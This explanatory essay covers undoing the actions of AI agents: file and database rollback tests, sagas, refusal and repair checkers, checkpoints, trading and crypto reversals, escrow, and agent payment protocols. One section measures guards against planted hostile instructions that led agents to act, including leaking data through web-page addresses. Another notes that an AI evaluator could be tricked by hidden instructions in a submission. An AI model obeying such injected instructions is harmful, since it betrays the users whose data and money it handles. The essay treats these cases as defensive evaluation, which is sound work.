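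Part of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who would notice a change and who could reverse it. If an agent moves a meeting in a shared calendar, the attendees may get a notification. Under the draft rules, such side effects don't matter, only whether somebody can move the meeting back. A stricter reader would say the change fails the third requirement because outsiders have seen it. Until the rules cover such cases, two careful people could give the same tool different labels.

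Developers of MCP tools can flag a tool as read-only or destructive, but these flags don't show whether an action can be undone or what undoing it would take. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the flags into their own classes, the result differed from their label for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. Because the labels were only drafts, the comparison can't show whether the translated flags or the labels were wrong more often.

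### Restoring a file that a colleague has since changed

Suppose an agent rewrites the first paragraph of a report, a colleague then corrects the fourth, and the manager later decides to undo the agent's rewrite. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to do this.

The simplest procedure for undoing an agent's edit to a file is to restore the whole file from a copy made before the edit. A more cautious procedure restores the copy only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did, and otherwise leaves the file for a person to sort out. The third, a three-way merge, compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, then removes the agent's changes and keeps those made by others.

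They ran each procedure on four small text files:

| What happened after the agent's edit | Whole-file restoration | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | original restored | original restored | original restored |
| Colleague edited another paragraph | colleague's work erased | left for a person | agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| Colleague edited the same line | colleague's work erased | left for a person | left for a person |

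The results were the same for all four files in every cell. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work in all eight cases with a later edit. In a fourth scenario, the system couldn't save a copy beforehand, so it treated the edit as irreversible and held it back.

A test that only compared the restored file with the original would have counted those eight losses as successes. Anyone testing an undo procedure therefore has to check that the mistake is gone and that later work is still there. PocketOS had the same problem on a larger scale, because Railway's copy lacked a weekend of corrections. The longer people work before somebody notices a mistake, the more work a simple restore will destroy.

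The edits in these tests came one after another, so the tests didn't cover a colleague saving the file while the system is restoring it. Even the cautious procedure might fail in that case.

### Undo commands that leave something behind

Programmers use Git to save a project's changes in steps called commits, and the usual way to undo a commit is to move back one step. In the ordinary case, this restored everything that Waghmare and Sufi measured. When the agent's commit completed a merge, which combines two lines of work, the undo restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. If a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, moving back one step removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

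Undoing database changes also had unexpected effects. Deleting a table that the agent had just created usually restored the database, but if the table numbered its rows automatically, a small empty internal table stayed behind, which is why creating a table is R2 and not R1. The leftover table is harmless, but in another test the undo erased a row that somebody had added to the new table, and the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

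ROLLBACK, the standard database command for cancelling a change, had no effect because the database had already made the change final by the time the tool replied. A different command did undo the change by restoring the old value, but only if the row still held the value the agent had written. If someone had changed the row since, the command left the newer value in place.

Whether closing a browser tab could be fully undone depended on the browser and the type of text field. When the researchers reopened a closed tab, text typed into a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich editor, which allows formatting such as bold and italics, was lost in all three.

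Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims about recovery, not as a representative sample, so the share that failed can't be used to estimate how often undo fails in ordinary use. But one counterexample, such as the merge in the case of Git commits, is enough to show that a label like "restorable" needs a condition.

### Pausing an agent before it acts

A class is useful in practice if it helps a system decide when to stop and ask a person. Waghmare and Sufi counted where different rules would have paused an agent in 2,158 recorded runs on two public test suites. In 949 of these runs, the material the agent read contained planted hostile instructions. The attack succeeded in 47 of them, and in 29 of those the researchers could link it to a particular action.

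Their preferred rule, the session guard, requires approval before any action in R2 to R4. Once the agent has read any data, the guard also treats every action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. This includes opening a web page, because an agent can put stolen data into the address it requests.

| Rule | Attack-linked actions paused, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
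|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every action that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web pages treated as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The guard paused 11 more attack-linked actions than the simple rule of asking before every write, but it also asked nine more times. The last row shows that all 11 came from how the guard treats web pages. Without that treatment, the five classes did about as well as the simple rule, so the result is better evidence for watching web requests than for the classes.

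The guard also saved people no work. Of 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 (about 15%) would have finished without a request for approval. Saving copies first, so that some file edits counted as restorable, removed only one request from the harmless runs. People who have to approve so many harmless actions may start to approve harmful ones too.

Nobody reran the agent with the guard in place, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone would have refused the 29 actions or that refusing them would have prevented harm. All the runs came from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 29 actions weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, the guard could still miss about one attack in ten, according to the formula from the staged releases.

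### Sagas and compensating steps

When nobody can restore the earlier state, the next best option is often to plan a way to compensate for each step. The idea comes from databases, where a transaction is a group of changes that takes effect either completely or not at all. A running transaction can block others from using data they need, which is tolerable for a second but not for several hours.

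Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long job into a sequence of short transactions, which they called a saga. Other transactions can run in between. The database guarantees that either every step finishes or compensating transactions amend the part that did. Write the steps as T<sub>1</sub> to T<sub>n</sub> and their compensating steps as C<sub>1</sub> to C<sub>n</sub>. If the first j steps finish and the next one fails, the system runs:

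T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub>, …, T<sub>j</sub>, C<sub>j</sub>, …, C<sub>2</sub>, C<sub>1</sub>

The compensating steps go in reverse because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

Suppose an agent arranges a business trip. It books a $400 flight, then a $300 hotel room, and emails a client to say when its user will arrive. Finally it tries to buy a conference ticket, but the conference has sold out. Without the conference there is no reason to travel, so the agent works backwards:

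| Completed step | Compensating step | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| T<sub>3</sub>: email the client | C<sub>3</sub>: send a correction | the client has read both emails |
| T<sub>2</sub>: book the hotel | C<sub>2</sub>: cancel for a full refund | nothing for the user |
| T<sub>1</sub>: book the flight | C<sub>1</sub>: cancel for a refund less $100 | the user has lost $100 |

The saga has worked as intended, but the user has lost $100 and the client may have rearranged her week. The agent could have avoided both by trying to buy the conference ticket first. It generally helps to put the steps most likely to fail first and the ones nobody can undo last.

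A saga also lets other people see its unfinished work. While the agent held the hotel's last room, another traveller may have found the hotel full and booked elsewhere, and cancelling the room doesn't bring her back. Korth's *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* describes a similar problem inside a database. If a second transaction has read a value that the first one wrote, undoing the first means undoing the second too, and then anything that relied on the second. The database may end up undoing far more than the original mistake. Compensation avoids this by leaving the other transactions alone and accepting some difference from the earlier state.

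Programmers traditionally write every compensating step in advance. In *SagaLLM*, Chang and Geng (2025) have a language model write these steps instead, and a separate agent checks the work. Their system keeps a lasting record of what each agent did and which steps depend on which, so if an airline cancels a flight, the system can find the hotel booking that no longer makes sense. In their planning tests, language models working alone often broke constraints or failed to recover from disruptions, and SagaLLM did significantly better.

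The best available compensation for the business trip still costs $100, so Chang and Geng overstate the result when they describe a failed sequence as returning the system to its original state. Their design also depends on the validation agent detecting incorrect compensating steps. A model that gets the airline's terms wrong when it books the flight could get them wrong again when it plans the refund.

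### Refusing actions that have no way back

Another approach checks, before the agent acts, whether the action can be undone. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests a program that compares each tool call with hand-written rules about what reverses what, then gives it a score between 0 and 1. An action with an exact inverse scores up to 1. An action that can only be compensated for scores less, depending on how much is lost, and one that uses something up or affects the outside world scores 0. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program refuses anything below 0.80.

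If the loss for the business flight were set at 0.25 to match the cancellation fee, the flight would score at most 0.75 and POLAR would refuse to book it. It would refuse the email as well. A strict limit is difficult to use because an assistant that can't book flights with a cancellation fee is of little use for travel.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They measured reward, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects how well the agent completed its tasks. Average reward was higher with POLAR than with no safety check in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four models improved on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18. The two that had done best without POLAR got worse, and each lost more than 0.2 on shop tasks.

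A likely reason is that weak agents make more bookings that should be refused, whereas a good agent mostly does what the customer wants, so POLAR hinders it. Kang and colleagues offer a similar explanation as a possible interpretation and warn that reward doesn't measure prevented harm. An agent could lose reward for an unfinished task whether it refused to issue a disastrous refund or refused a good exchange.

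When POLAR refuses, its rules at least show which step had no acceptable inverse, so a person can check whether the rule was right. But any undo sequence it finds is only a candidate, because POLAR doesn't carry it out. The Git tests show how an undo that should work in theory can fail in a particular context.

### Undoing a repair that makes things worse

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, apply the same idea to agents that repair cloud services. Engineers are reluctant to let agents do this because a bad repair can turn a small fault into a large one. STRATUS measures how bad things are with a weighted sum:

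severity = w<sub>1</sub> × alerts + w<sub>2</sub> × broken service commitments + w<sub>3</sub> × lost capacity

Before a repair, the system records the current state. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands and measures severity again. If severity is no higher than before, the changes stay. If it has risen, or the service has crashed, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last.

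In one example, an upgrade raises severity from 15 to 22 and then lowers it to 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. In another, a faulty upgrade raises severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so STRATUS undoes the upgrade and severity returns to 15. The system can therefore try a repair that raises severity at first, because it can undo the repair if severity doesn't come down.

STRATUS refuses any command that cannot be undone, or replaces it with one that can. When the agent asks to delete a file, for example, STRATUS moves the file to a backup volume instead. On two sets of test problems, STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents. Chen and colleagues credit much of this improvement to its ability to undo a failed repair and try another.

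They also prove that severity never ends up above its starting level, assuming that the undo restores the recorded state exactly. They concede that this is hard in practice, particularly when a service has interacted with anything outside itself. The proof also doesn't cover what happens during the repair. If a customer tried to pay while severity was at 30 and gave up, returning it to 15 doesn't recover the sale.

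STRATUS lets only one of its agents change the system at a time, so undoing that agent's changes doesn't erase another agent's later work. This lock doesn't cover people, so an engineer who adjusted the same service by hand during a repair could still lose that change when STRATUS undoes its own.

### Changing a request halfway through

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) studies how much an agent has to undo when it has done what its user asked and the user then changes their mind. Under the paper's rule, the agent finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new request and can't be exactly reversed, goes back to just before it, and keeps everything earlier. If the business traveller decides after the email that she wants a different hotel, the agent keeps the flight and starts again from the hotel.

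The researchers compared this with other approaches, including starting the whole task again, in 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3. Another language model scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the changed request | Quality | Completed steps thrown away | Undo actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 3.44 |
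| Carry on without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 | 0 |

Restarting threw away 14.6 times as many steps as the selective approach, for no clear gain in quality. It also needed more than four times as many undo actions, each of which might incur a cancellation fee or require another awkward email. However, the selective approach used about 17% more computing, measured by the text the models processed. When users only added a requirement, carrying on without undoing anything did just as well.

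The tools were simulated, so no airline actually kept a fee and no client actually received a correction. Zhai and colleagues also argue from their definitions that better planning can't remove these consequences once the agent has acted; a more capable agent still can't unsend an email, for example. They suggest building tools that can reverse or compensate for their own actions, and leaving irreversible steps until late in the task.

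They class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi class it as irreversible because the recipient can't forget it. The first view is more sensible for the traveller's arrival time, since a correction solves most of the problem, but only the second is safe for the retailer's leaked addresses. A single label for "send email" is therefore not enough, because the right classification depends on what the email contains and who will read it.

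### Why restoring an agent's memory doesn't restore the world

Some systems save checkpoints of an agent so that it can go back and try again after an error. The agent's memory is mostly text, and Zhai and colleagues note that a system can always cut that text back to an earlier point. But the agent's effects on the outside world may not be reversible, and restoring only the memory or only the outside world can make things worse.

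Suppose a system saves a checkpoint of the travel agent at 10:00. The agent books the hotel at 10:05 and crashes at 10:10. The system restores the 10:00 checkpoint, which has no record of the booking. The agent may then book the same room again, or book a different hotel and leave its user with reservations at both. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that several recent studies have shown both kinds of failure.

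The remedy is to keep a record of completed outside actions separately from the checkpoint. When the agent restarts, the system gives it the existing hotel confirmation from the record instead of booking again. ACRFence keeps such a log, but it works only if somebody has correctly identified which actions are irreversible. Another system, Planarian, saves the local state and records a compensating action for each remote change. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Planarian assumes that those compensating actions exist and will succeed. If an airline's website is down, for example, Planarian can't cancel a booking there, at least until the site is working again.

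*AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's working text and its environment together, so that the two match. It also keeps information from the failed attempt, which helps because an agent restored exactly to its earlier state could easily make the same mistake again. This works well for files on a machine that the system controls, but it can't restore a client's inbox.

Tools for rolling back an agent's changes remain uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and describes rollback as the rarest capability in the cycle of storing, using and correcting that information.

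### Who should pay for reversals

Reversing most of the outside effects in these examples requires help from someone else, such as a hotel or a bank. Chan and colleagues, who use "rollback" broadly enough to include such help, proposed building infrastructure for it, including the means to reverse an agent's actions and a standard way for people to request a reversal. Banks and social media companies can already reverse some actions, but they might need to handle many more requests if attackers often hijack agents. Other industries would have to build this infrastructure from scratch.

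Reliable reversal could also make people more willing to let their agents deal with strangers. Chan and colleagues suggest that two users' agents could make a trade on the condition that it can be reversed if an independent monitor finds that one agent tricked the other into breaking its rules. This condition provides some of the protection of escrow, although the payment has already gone through.

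Somebody has to assess all these requests, and a buyer who regrets a purchase could falsely blame the agent. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could step in if merchants resist and the benefits are large enough, as the US did by giving consumers the right to dispute fraudulent credit card charges.

An example with invented figures illustrates their worry about moral hazard, which is that users will watch their agents less carefully. An agent does a family's shopping and has a 10% chance each month of making a $200 mistake. Checking its orders takes time that the family values at $5 a month and cuts the chance to 4%. If the family bears the loss, checking saves it $12 a month on average, so it checks. If a free rollback service covers every mistake, checking saves the family nothing, so it stops, and the average cost to the service rises from $8 a month to $20.

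The insurance terms that Chan and colleagues propose as an answer would have quite different effects on this family, depending on whether the service charges a premium, a deductible (a fixed amount of each loss) or a co-payment (a share of it):

| Terms of the rollback service | Family's average saving from checking | Does the family check? | Service's average monthly payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free and complete | $0 | no | $20 |
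| Flat premium, complete cover | $0 | no | $20 |
| Family pays 20% of each loss | $2.40 | no | $16 |
| Family pays the first $100 | $6 | yes | $4 |

A flat premium pays for the service but gives the family no reason to be careful, because it costs the same whether or not the agent makes a mistake. A small co-payment gives them too little reason. The $100 deductible gives them enough, but they lose the $100 even when no amount of checking would have caught the mistake.

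The deductible also doesn't make the agent's developer more careful, although the developer could probably prevent more mistakes than any family could. Chan and colleagues ask whether access to rollback should depend on how reliable the agent is. One way would be to charge the developer a premium based on how often its agents' actions need reversing. A developer who halved its agents' mistakes would then pay less, and the family could have a smaller deductible.

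## Trades and payments: cancellation, escrow and delay

Banks and exchanges can often return money, but by then somebody else usually has it and may have acted on the belief that the deal was final. On 1 August 2012, a software fault caused Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, to make more than four million unwanted trades in about 45 minutes. Knight asked for many of them to be cancelled, but the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million.

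### How Knight's software kept trading

Knight Capital's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains why the router failed to stop once it had bought or sold the amount the customer wanted.

In the days before the fault, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, a few at a time, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still had a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched this feature on. In 2005, Knight had also moved the counter that controlled when the feature stopped, without retesting the feature. When the market opened, the eighth server therefore kept trading on 212 customer orders that it had already filled, making about 19,000 trades for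 each order.

Installing the code in stages was unlikely to reveal the fault, because the exchange programme that used the new code didn't start until 1 August. Knight did have a warning that morning. From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the old feature, but nobody acted on them before trading began at 9.30.

Knight's staff then tried to roll back the new code by removing it from the seven servers where it was working. This activated the old feature on those servers too and made the problem worse. The staff had no written guidance on when to revoke the router's ability to trade by disconnecting it from the market.

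An automatic limit could have stopped the trading much sooner. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Knight mistakenly bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back. These positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute, and at that rate the account would have passed its limit in about a second.

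### Why most of the trades stood

Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak report in *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market* that the exchange cancelled only trades at prices at least 30% above or below the stock's opening price. Knight had traded 154 stocks, and six of them had trades cancelled. One of the six was Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the day before and reached $14.76.

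The 30% threshold dates from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when many US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Exchanges later cancelled trades at least 60% away from the earlier price, and traders complained that they couldn't have known the cutoff in advance. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Changes Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010) set the threshold at 30% for events involving 20 or more stocks, initially as a pilot, and reduced the exchanges' discretion. The idea behind such thresholds is that a trader who gets a price that far from the market should realise it may be a mistake.

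A trader who gets a more ordinary price needs to know that the deal will stand. Lawyers call this finality, meaning that after a certain point neither side can have the transfer undone just because it regrets it. The term usually refers to settlement, when shares and money change hands. In 2012 settlement came three business days after the trade. An exchange that cancelled Knight's trades on the same day would therefore not have had to recover any shares, but other traders had already relied on those trades.

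Suppose a stock normally costs $10 and Knight's buying pushes it up by about 30%. A dealer sells Knight 1,000 shares at $13.10 and buys 1,000 from someone else at $12.90 to replace them. Only her sale is more than 30% above the normal price. The price then returns to $10.

| What the exchange does | Dealer's position | Dealer's result |
|---|---|---|
| Lets both trades stand | no shares left over | gains $200 |
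| Cancels the sale to Knight | 1,000 extra shares, bought at $12.90 | loses $2,900 |
| Lowers the sale price to $12.99, just inside the threshold | no shares left over | gains $90 |

Four firms that commented on the 2010 rules raised this risk and preferred changing a trade's price rather than cancelling it. One of them, Knight, also wanted exchanges to follow principles instead of numerical thresholds.

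After its own fault, Knight unsuccessfully asked the SEC to let it cancel more of the trades, according to an Associated Press story in the Lincoln Daily News (2012). Its chief executive, Tom Joyce, said that "by any definition this was an error" and that he would have liked more flexibility. It was clearly an error, but Knight's trading partners hadn't made it and couldn't have prevented it, and cancelling more trades would have moved part of the loss to them. SEC chair Mary Schapiro said in a statement quoted in CMS's *SEC* (2012) that clear rules on which trades exchanges could cancel had given the market certainty.

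Cancellation also couldn't have helped everyone the fault affected. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading, and the price moved by more than 10%. An investor who bought one of these stocks from another investor may have overpaid because of Knight without trading with it.

Knight survived by selling a large part of itself to a group of financial firms for about $1.50 a share. Its shares had closed at $6.94 on the day of the fault. In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the first case under the rule that requires brokers to control such risks, according to the SEC (2013).

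### The DAO's waiting period

The DAO was an investment fund run by a program on Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep and check together, with no central operator who can reverse an entry. Investors paid in ether, Ethereum's currency, and received tokens that represented their share.

On 17 June 2016, an attacker began to drain the fund through its "split" function, which let investors move their share into a new fund. The attacker's program called the function again before the first call finished, and so collected the same share many times. But the ether went into a new fund, and new funds had a set-up period. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin told users that day, in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016), that the attacker couldn't withdraw anything for about 27 days.

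The first plan was to freeze the ether with a "soft fork", a change that would make Ethereum's computers reject any transaction taking ether out of The DAO or its offshoots. Buterin wrote that this would keep the attacker from withdrawing the ether after the 27 days and leave plenty of time to discuss further steps. Meanwhile, a group of friendly hackers used the same flaw to move the fund's remaining ether, originally worth about $100 million, to another contract before anyone else could steal it. Hacking Distributed (2016) expected the soft fork to take effect on 30 June.

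Two days before that date, Lange (2016) warned in *Security Alert* of a flaw in the soft fork itself. Ethereum users normally pay a fee for the computing their transactions need. Under the new rule, a computer could run a whole transaction, then reject it and collect no fee. An attacker could therefore have slowed the whole network for free, and the soft fork never took effect. A waiting period of two weeks instead of four would have left almost no time for a second plan.

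The second plan was a "hard fork", which changed the ledger directly. On 15 July, Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, announced that a vote would decide whether the main Ethereum software would adopt the fork by default. He wrote that no decision was the right one and that time was short. On 20 July, the fork moved about 12 million ether from the attacker's fund and the friendly hackers' contract into a new contract, where investors could exchange every 100 of their tokens for one ether.

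The fork came 33 days after the attack, six days after the end of the 27 days Buterin had given. It was still in time because, when the set-up period ended, the attacker could only start the process of withdrawing the ether.

The fork added one forced transfer that sent the stolen ether back. Fortune (2016) called it "a full rollback" of the malicious transactions, but the ledger kept its record of the theft and of every unrelated payment since 17 June. Because units of ether are interchangeable, the transfer came close to restoring the investors' position, although they had been without their money for over a month.

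### The objections and the surviving chain

When Buterin (2016) announced the result in *Hard Fork Completed*, about 85% of the miners, who run the computers that add entries to the ledger, were working on the changed version. Others kept the original version running as Ethereum Classic. On that ledger nobody had moved the ether out of the attacker's fund, so the theft was reversed only for people who accepted the new ledger.

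Ethereum Classic's supporters argued in a "declaration of independence" that a ledger is valuable because nobody can change it. A majority that can take ether from a thief can also take it from someone who is just unpopular, and people in different countries may disagree about who deserves to lose it. They also complained that the vote was unrepresentative, and that the organisers had called it unofficial until shortly before relying on it.

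Part of this is persuasive. Wilcke announced only five days before the fork that the vote would set the default, and the count was due even earlier than the fork. That is very little notice for a decision about other people's property, and an investor who trusts that no one can alter a ledger has good reason to object when somebody does. But the supporters' principle would have let the attacker keep money that The DAO's investors had never agreed to give away. The fork at least left dissenters with a ledger of their own. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) wrote that the Ethereum Foundation would focus on the new chain but had never opposed other chains that used the same code.

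The split also caused new losses. Everyone who had held ether before the fork now held coins on both chains, and a signed payment on one was also valid on the other. If an exchange paid a customer ten ether on the new chain, the customer could copy the exchange's signed instruction to the old chain and collect ten coins there too. Ethereum Classic's declaration blames the fork's developers for leaving out a protection against this and says exchanges and thousands of users lost coins as a result.

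### Why nobody reversed the Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion of ether from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit during a routine transfer between two of its own wallets. No waiting period applied, so the thieves could move the ether at once. Bybit's chief executive, cited in the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, estimated that they had converted about 86% of it into bitcoin by 20 March, 27 days after the theft. The DAO's attacker had to wait about that long before starting to withdraw.

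Some people called for a rollback, and Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, suggested that it might be put to a community vote. According to Sherwood News, Ethereum developer Tim Beiko called the idea "technically intractable". By the time anyone could have agreed on a change, the thieves had sold ether to people who may not have known where it came from. Taking it back would have moved the loss to those buyers, and cancelling every transaction since the theft would have undone millions of honest ones. Many more financial services depended on Ethereum's ledger in 2025 than in 2016.

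Blockworks' *The Ethereum ‘rollback’ idea was a joke* claims that no serious person proposed a rollback, which is hard to reconcile with Zhou's suggestion of a vote. But it makes a useful comparison with 2017, when a fault in wallets made by the company Parity permanently locked $180 million. The money had not moved and one of Ethereum's founders owned some of it, yet the network didn't intervene. The DAO's waiting period made a reversal possible, but most of the network still had to agree to it.

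### How escrow works

The DAO's investors were lucky that a set-up period happened to delay the thief. Escrow delays a transfer on purpose and settles in advance who decides what happens to the money. Suppose a company hires a translator for €2,000:

1. **Deposit.** The company pays the €2,000 to a holder, such as an escrow agent or a program on a blockchain. The translator can see that the money exists, but can't spend it yet.
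2. **Condition.** Both sides agree on what will release the money, such as delivery of all 40 pages by Friday.
3. **Judge.** Somebody decides whether the translator has met the condition. It could be the company, the holder, an independent reviewer or a program that counts the pages.
4. **Release or return.** If the translator has met the condition, the holder pays her. Otherwise it returns the money to the company. They also need a rule for what happens if the judge never answers, or the money could stay with the holder indefinitely.

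Escrow protects a company that hires a translator from losing its money if the translator disappears, and it protects the translator if the company won't pay. With a holding period, the money is released once a set time passes without anyone reporting a problem.

### How long to hold a payment

A longer hold catches more thefts but delays more honest payments. Suppose a bank handles 10,000 payments, ten of which go to thieves, and somebody discovers each theft after two days on average. A simple model, the exponential distribution, assumes that an undiscovered theft is equally likely to come to light in the next hour however long it has gone unnoticed. With a hold of h days, the share of thefts that somebody discovers in time is:

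share caught = 1 − e<sup>−h/2</sup>

For a three-day hold, that is 1 − e<sup>−1.5</sup>, or about 78%.

| Length of hold | Thefts caught | Thefts missed, of ten | Total delay to honest payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10 | none |
| 1 day | 39% | 6.1 | 9,990 days |
| 3 days | 78% | 2.2 | 29,970 days |
| 6 days | 95% | 0.5 | 59,940 days |

A three-day delay is long enough to catch nearly eight of the ten thefts. Extending it to six days catches fewer than two more and doubles the wait for honest customers.

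Holding only suspicious payments causes much less delay. Suppose the bank's software flags 200 payments, including eight of the ten thefts. Holding those 200 for three days would catch about six thefts and delay 192 honest payments by a total of 576 days. That is about a fiftieth of the delay from holding every payment, although the bank would catch one or two fewer thefts.

The model overstates how much delaying payments helps against some frauds, because it assumes that the time of discovery doesn't depend on when the money arrives. A man sending money to a woman he met online may realise that she is deceiving him only when she stops answering. If the bank holds his payment for three days, she can keep writing to him until it goes through, so he may not find out in time to cancel it.

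### What escrow can't do

Escrow controls only the money. It can't make a buyer forget a confidential report, or heal a pedestrian hurt by a builder's scaffolding.

A vague condition causes a different problem, because a program can count 40 pages but a person has to judge whether the translation is "good". The translator and the company may disagree in good faith, and each has €2,000 at stake. Agreeing on a sample page or a named reviewer at the start would make a dispute easier to settle, though one could still happen.

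Once the escrow holder releases the payment, it has nothing left to return. If the company discovers a mistranslated dosage a month later, it has to ask the translator for its money back or sue her, as it would have done without escrow.

The holder can also fail. A person or company that holds the money may steal it, go bankrupt or release it to an impostor. A program has no motive to steal, but a flaw in it can let someone else take the money, as happened with The DAO. The Parity fault instead left nobody able to get the money out. After the attack on The DAO, Buterin advised developers not to put more than about $10 million into most contracts until they had better ways of finding and fixing such flaws.

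### Card disputes and bank transfers

With card payments, unlike escrow, the merchant usually gets the money first and the customer can dispute the charge later. Under the US Fair Credit Billing Act, a credit card customer has 60 days from the statement to report in writing a billing error, such as a charge for goods that never arrived. If the card company accepts the claim, it refunds the customer and normally recovers the money from the merchant through the merchant's bank.

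Being able to reverse a payment gives customers time to discover a problem without delaying their purchases. But for some time after a sale, the merchant can't be sure of keeping the money. If a customer falsely claims that a $300 bicycle never arrived, the merchant could lose both the bicycle and the $300. If the merchant has gone out of business, its bank may have to pay, so banks sometimes hold back part of a risky merchant's takings for months, which is a form of escrow.

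Bank transfers offer less protection because the customer sends the money herself, and a thief can move it on within minutes. Since 7 October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most consumers whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for thieves among its own customers.

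UK reimbursement compensates the victim even if nobody recovers the money from the thief. Banks can usually deduct up to £100 from a claim, which limits moral hazard as an insurance deductible does. They can also refuse customers who took part in the fraud or were grossly negligent, although the negligence exception doesn't apply to vulnerable customers.

Since 30 October 2024, a separate UK rule has let a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud hold an outgoing payment until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order. Normally the bank must complete the payment by the end of the next business day. It must tell the customer about the delay and cover any resulting interest or charges. This compensation could cover a late fee for a customer buying a house, but it wouldn't get them the house if the seller accepted another offer.

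| Method | When it acts | Who bears the loss if the thief keeps the money | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow | before the recipient can spend the money | usually nobody, if the holder still has the money | no help after release |
| Card dispute | after payment | usually the merchant or its bank | false claims against honest merchants |
| UK reimbursement | after payment | the two banks, up to the limit | doesn't recover the money |
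| UK payment delay | before the money leaves | nobody, if the bank finds the fraud in time | honest payments wait too |

Payment delays and reimbursement work well together. A bank that must pay half the cost of a fraud has a stronger reason to use its power to delay a suspicious payment, and reimbursement covers many of the frauds that delays miss.

### How AI agents pay

In 2025, several companies published systems that let AI agents buy things for their users. The systems differ mainly in how precisely the user has to approve a purchase and in whether anyone can reverse it.

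Google published its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. If the user is present, she approves a specific basket and price with a digital signature. If she isn't, she signs a more general instruction in advance, which can include a price limit and an expiry time. The signed documents are meant to be evidence in a dispute, for example by showing that the agent paid $180 when the user had allowed $120. They are less useful if the user asked for "comfortable running shoes" and the agent bought a pair that hurts, because whether shoes are "comfortable" is as hard to judge as whether a translation is "good".

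The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe also published in September 2025, gives the merchant a payment token instead of the user's card number. The token works for one merchant, up to a maximum amount, until it expires. Stripe's version can also be revoked, which prevents the payment if the merchant hasn't yet charged the token. After the charge, the user has to get a refund from the merchant or dispute the card payment.

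A limit on each purchase doesn't limit the total. The fault at Knight produced millions of small trades, none of which would have been alarming by itself. If an agent gets stuck in a loop and requests a new $50 token every second, each token is within its limit, but the user has spent $3,000 after a minute. A daily limit of $200 would stop the agent after four purchases. Somebody outside the agent has to enforce that limit, just as Knight needed software that could add up its router's trades and stop it.

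Coinbase's x402, introduced in May 2025, is designed for small automatic payments between programs, usually in cryptocurrency. An agent requests data from a server, receives a price and sends a signed payment with its next request. This suits purchases of a fraction of a cent, where a card payment would cost more than the data. The payment settles on a blockchain, so no card company can reverse it, and an agent that pays for useless data depends on the seller for a refund.

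Some developers have therefore proposed escrow for larger jobs between agents. Under ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard from 2026, a client puts the fee for a job into a contract. A named evaluator then decides whether to pay the agent that did the work or refund the client. The client can also reclaim the fee if the deadline passes. The evaluator may be a person, a program or another AI agent.

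An AI evaluator could settle thousands of small jobs that no person would have time to check. But it might make the same mistake as the agent it is judging, especially if both use the same model, or approve bad work because the submission contains hidden instructions to do so. A client may reasonably accept that risk for a job worth a few cents. It would be safer to name a human reviewer for a €2,000 translation of dosage instructions and hold the payment until she has finished.

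## Automated welfare debts in Australia and the legal treatment of irreparable harm

From July 2015 to November 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government used computers to estimate what people on benefits had earned. It collected debts based on those estimates without first checking that the money was owed, leaving people to prove the estimates wrong. The government then withdrew the permission to raise debts from estimates alone and later refunded the money, but a public inquiry linked at least three suicides to the scheme.

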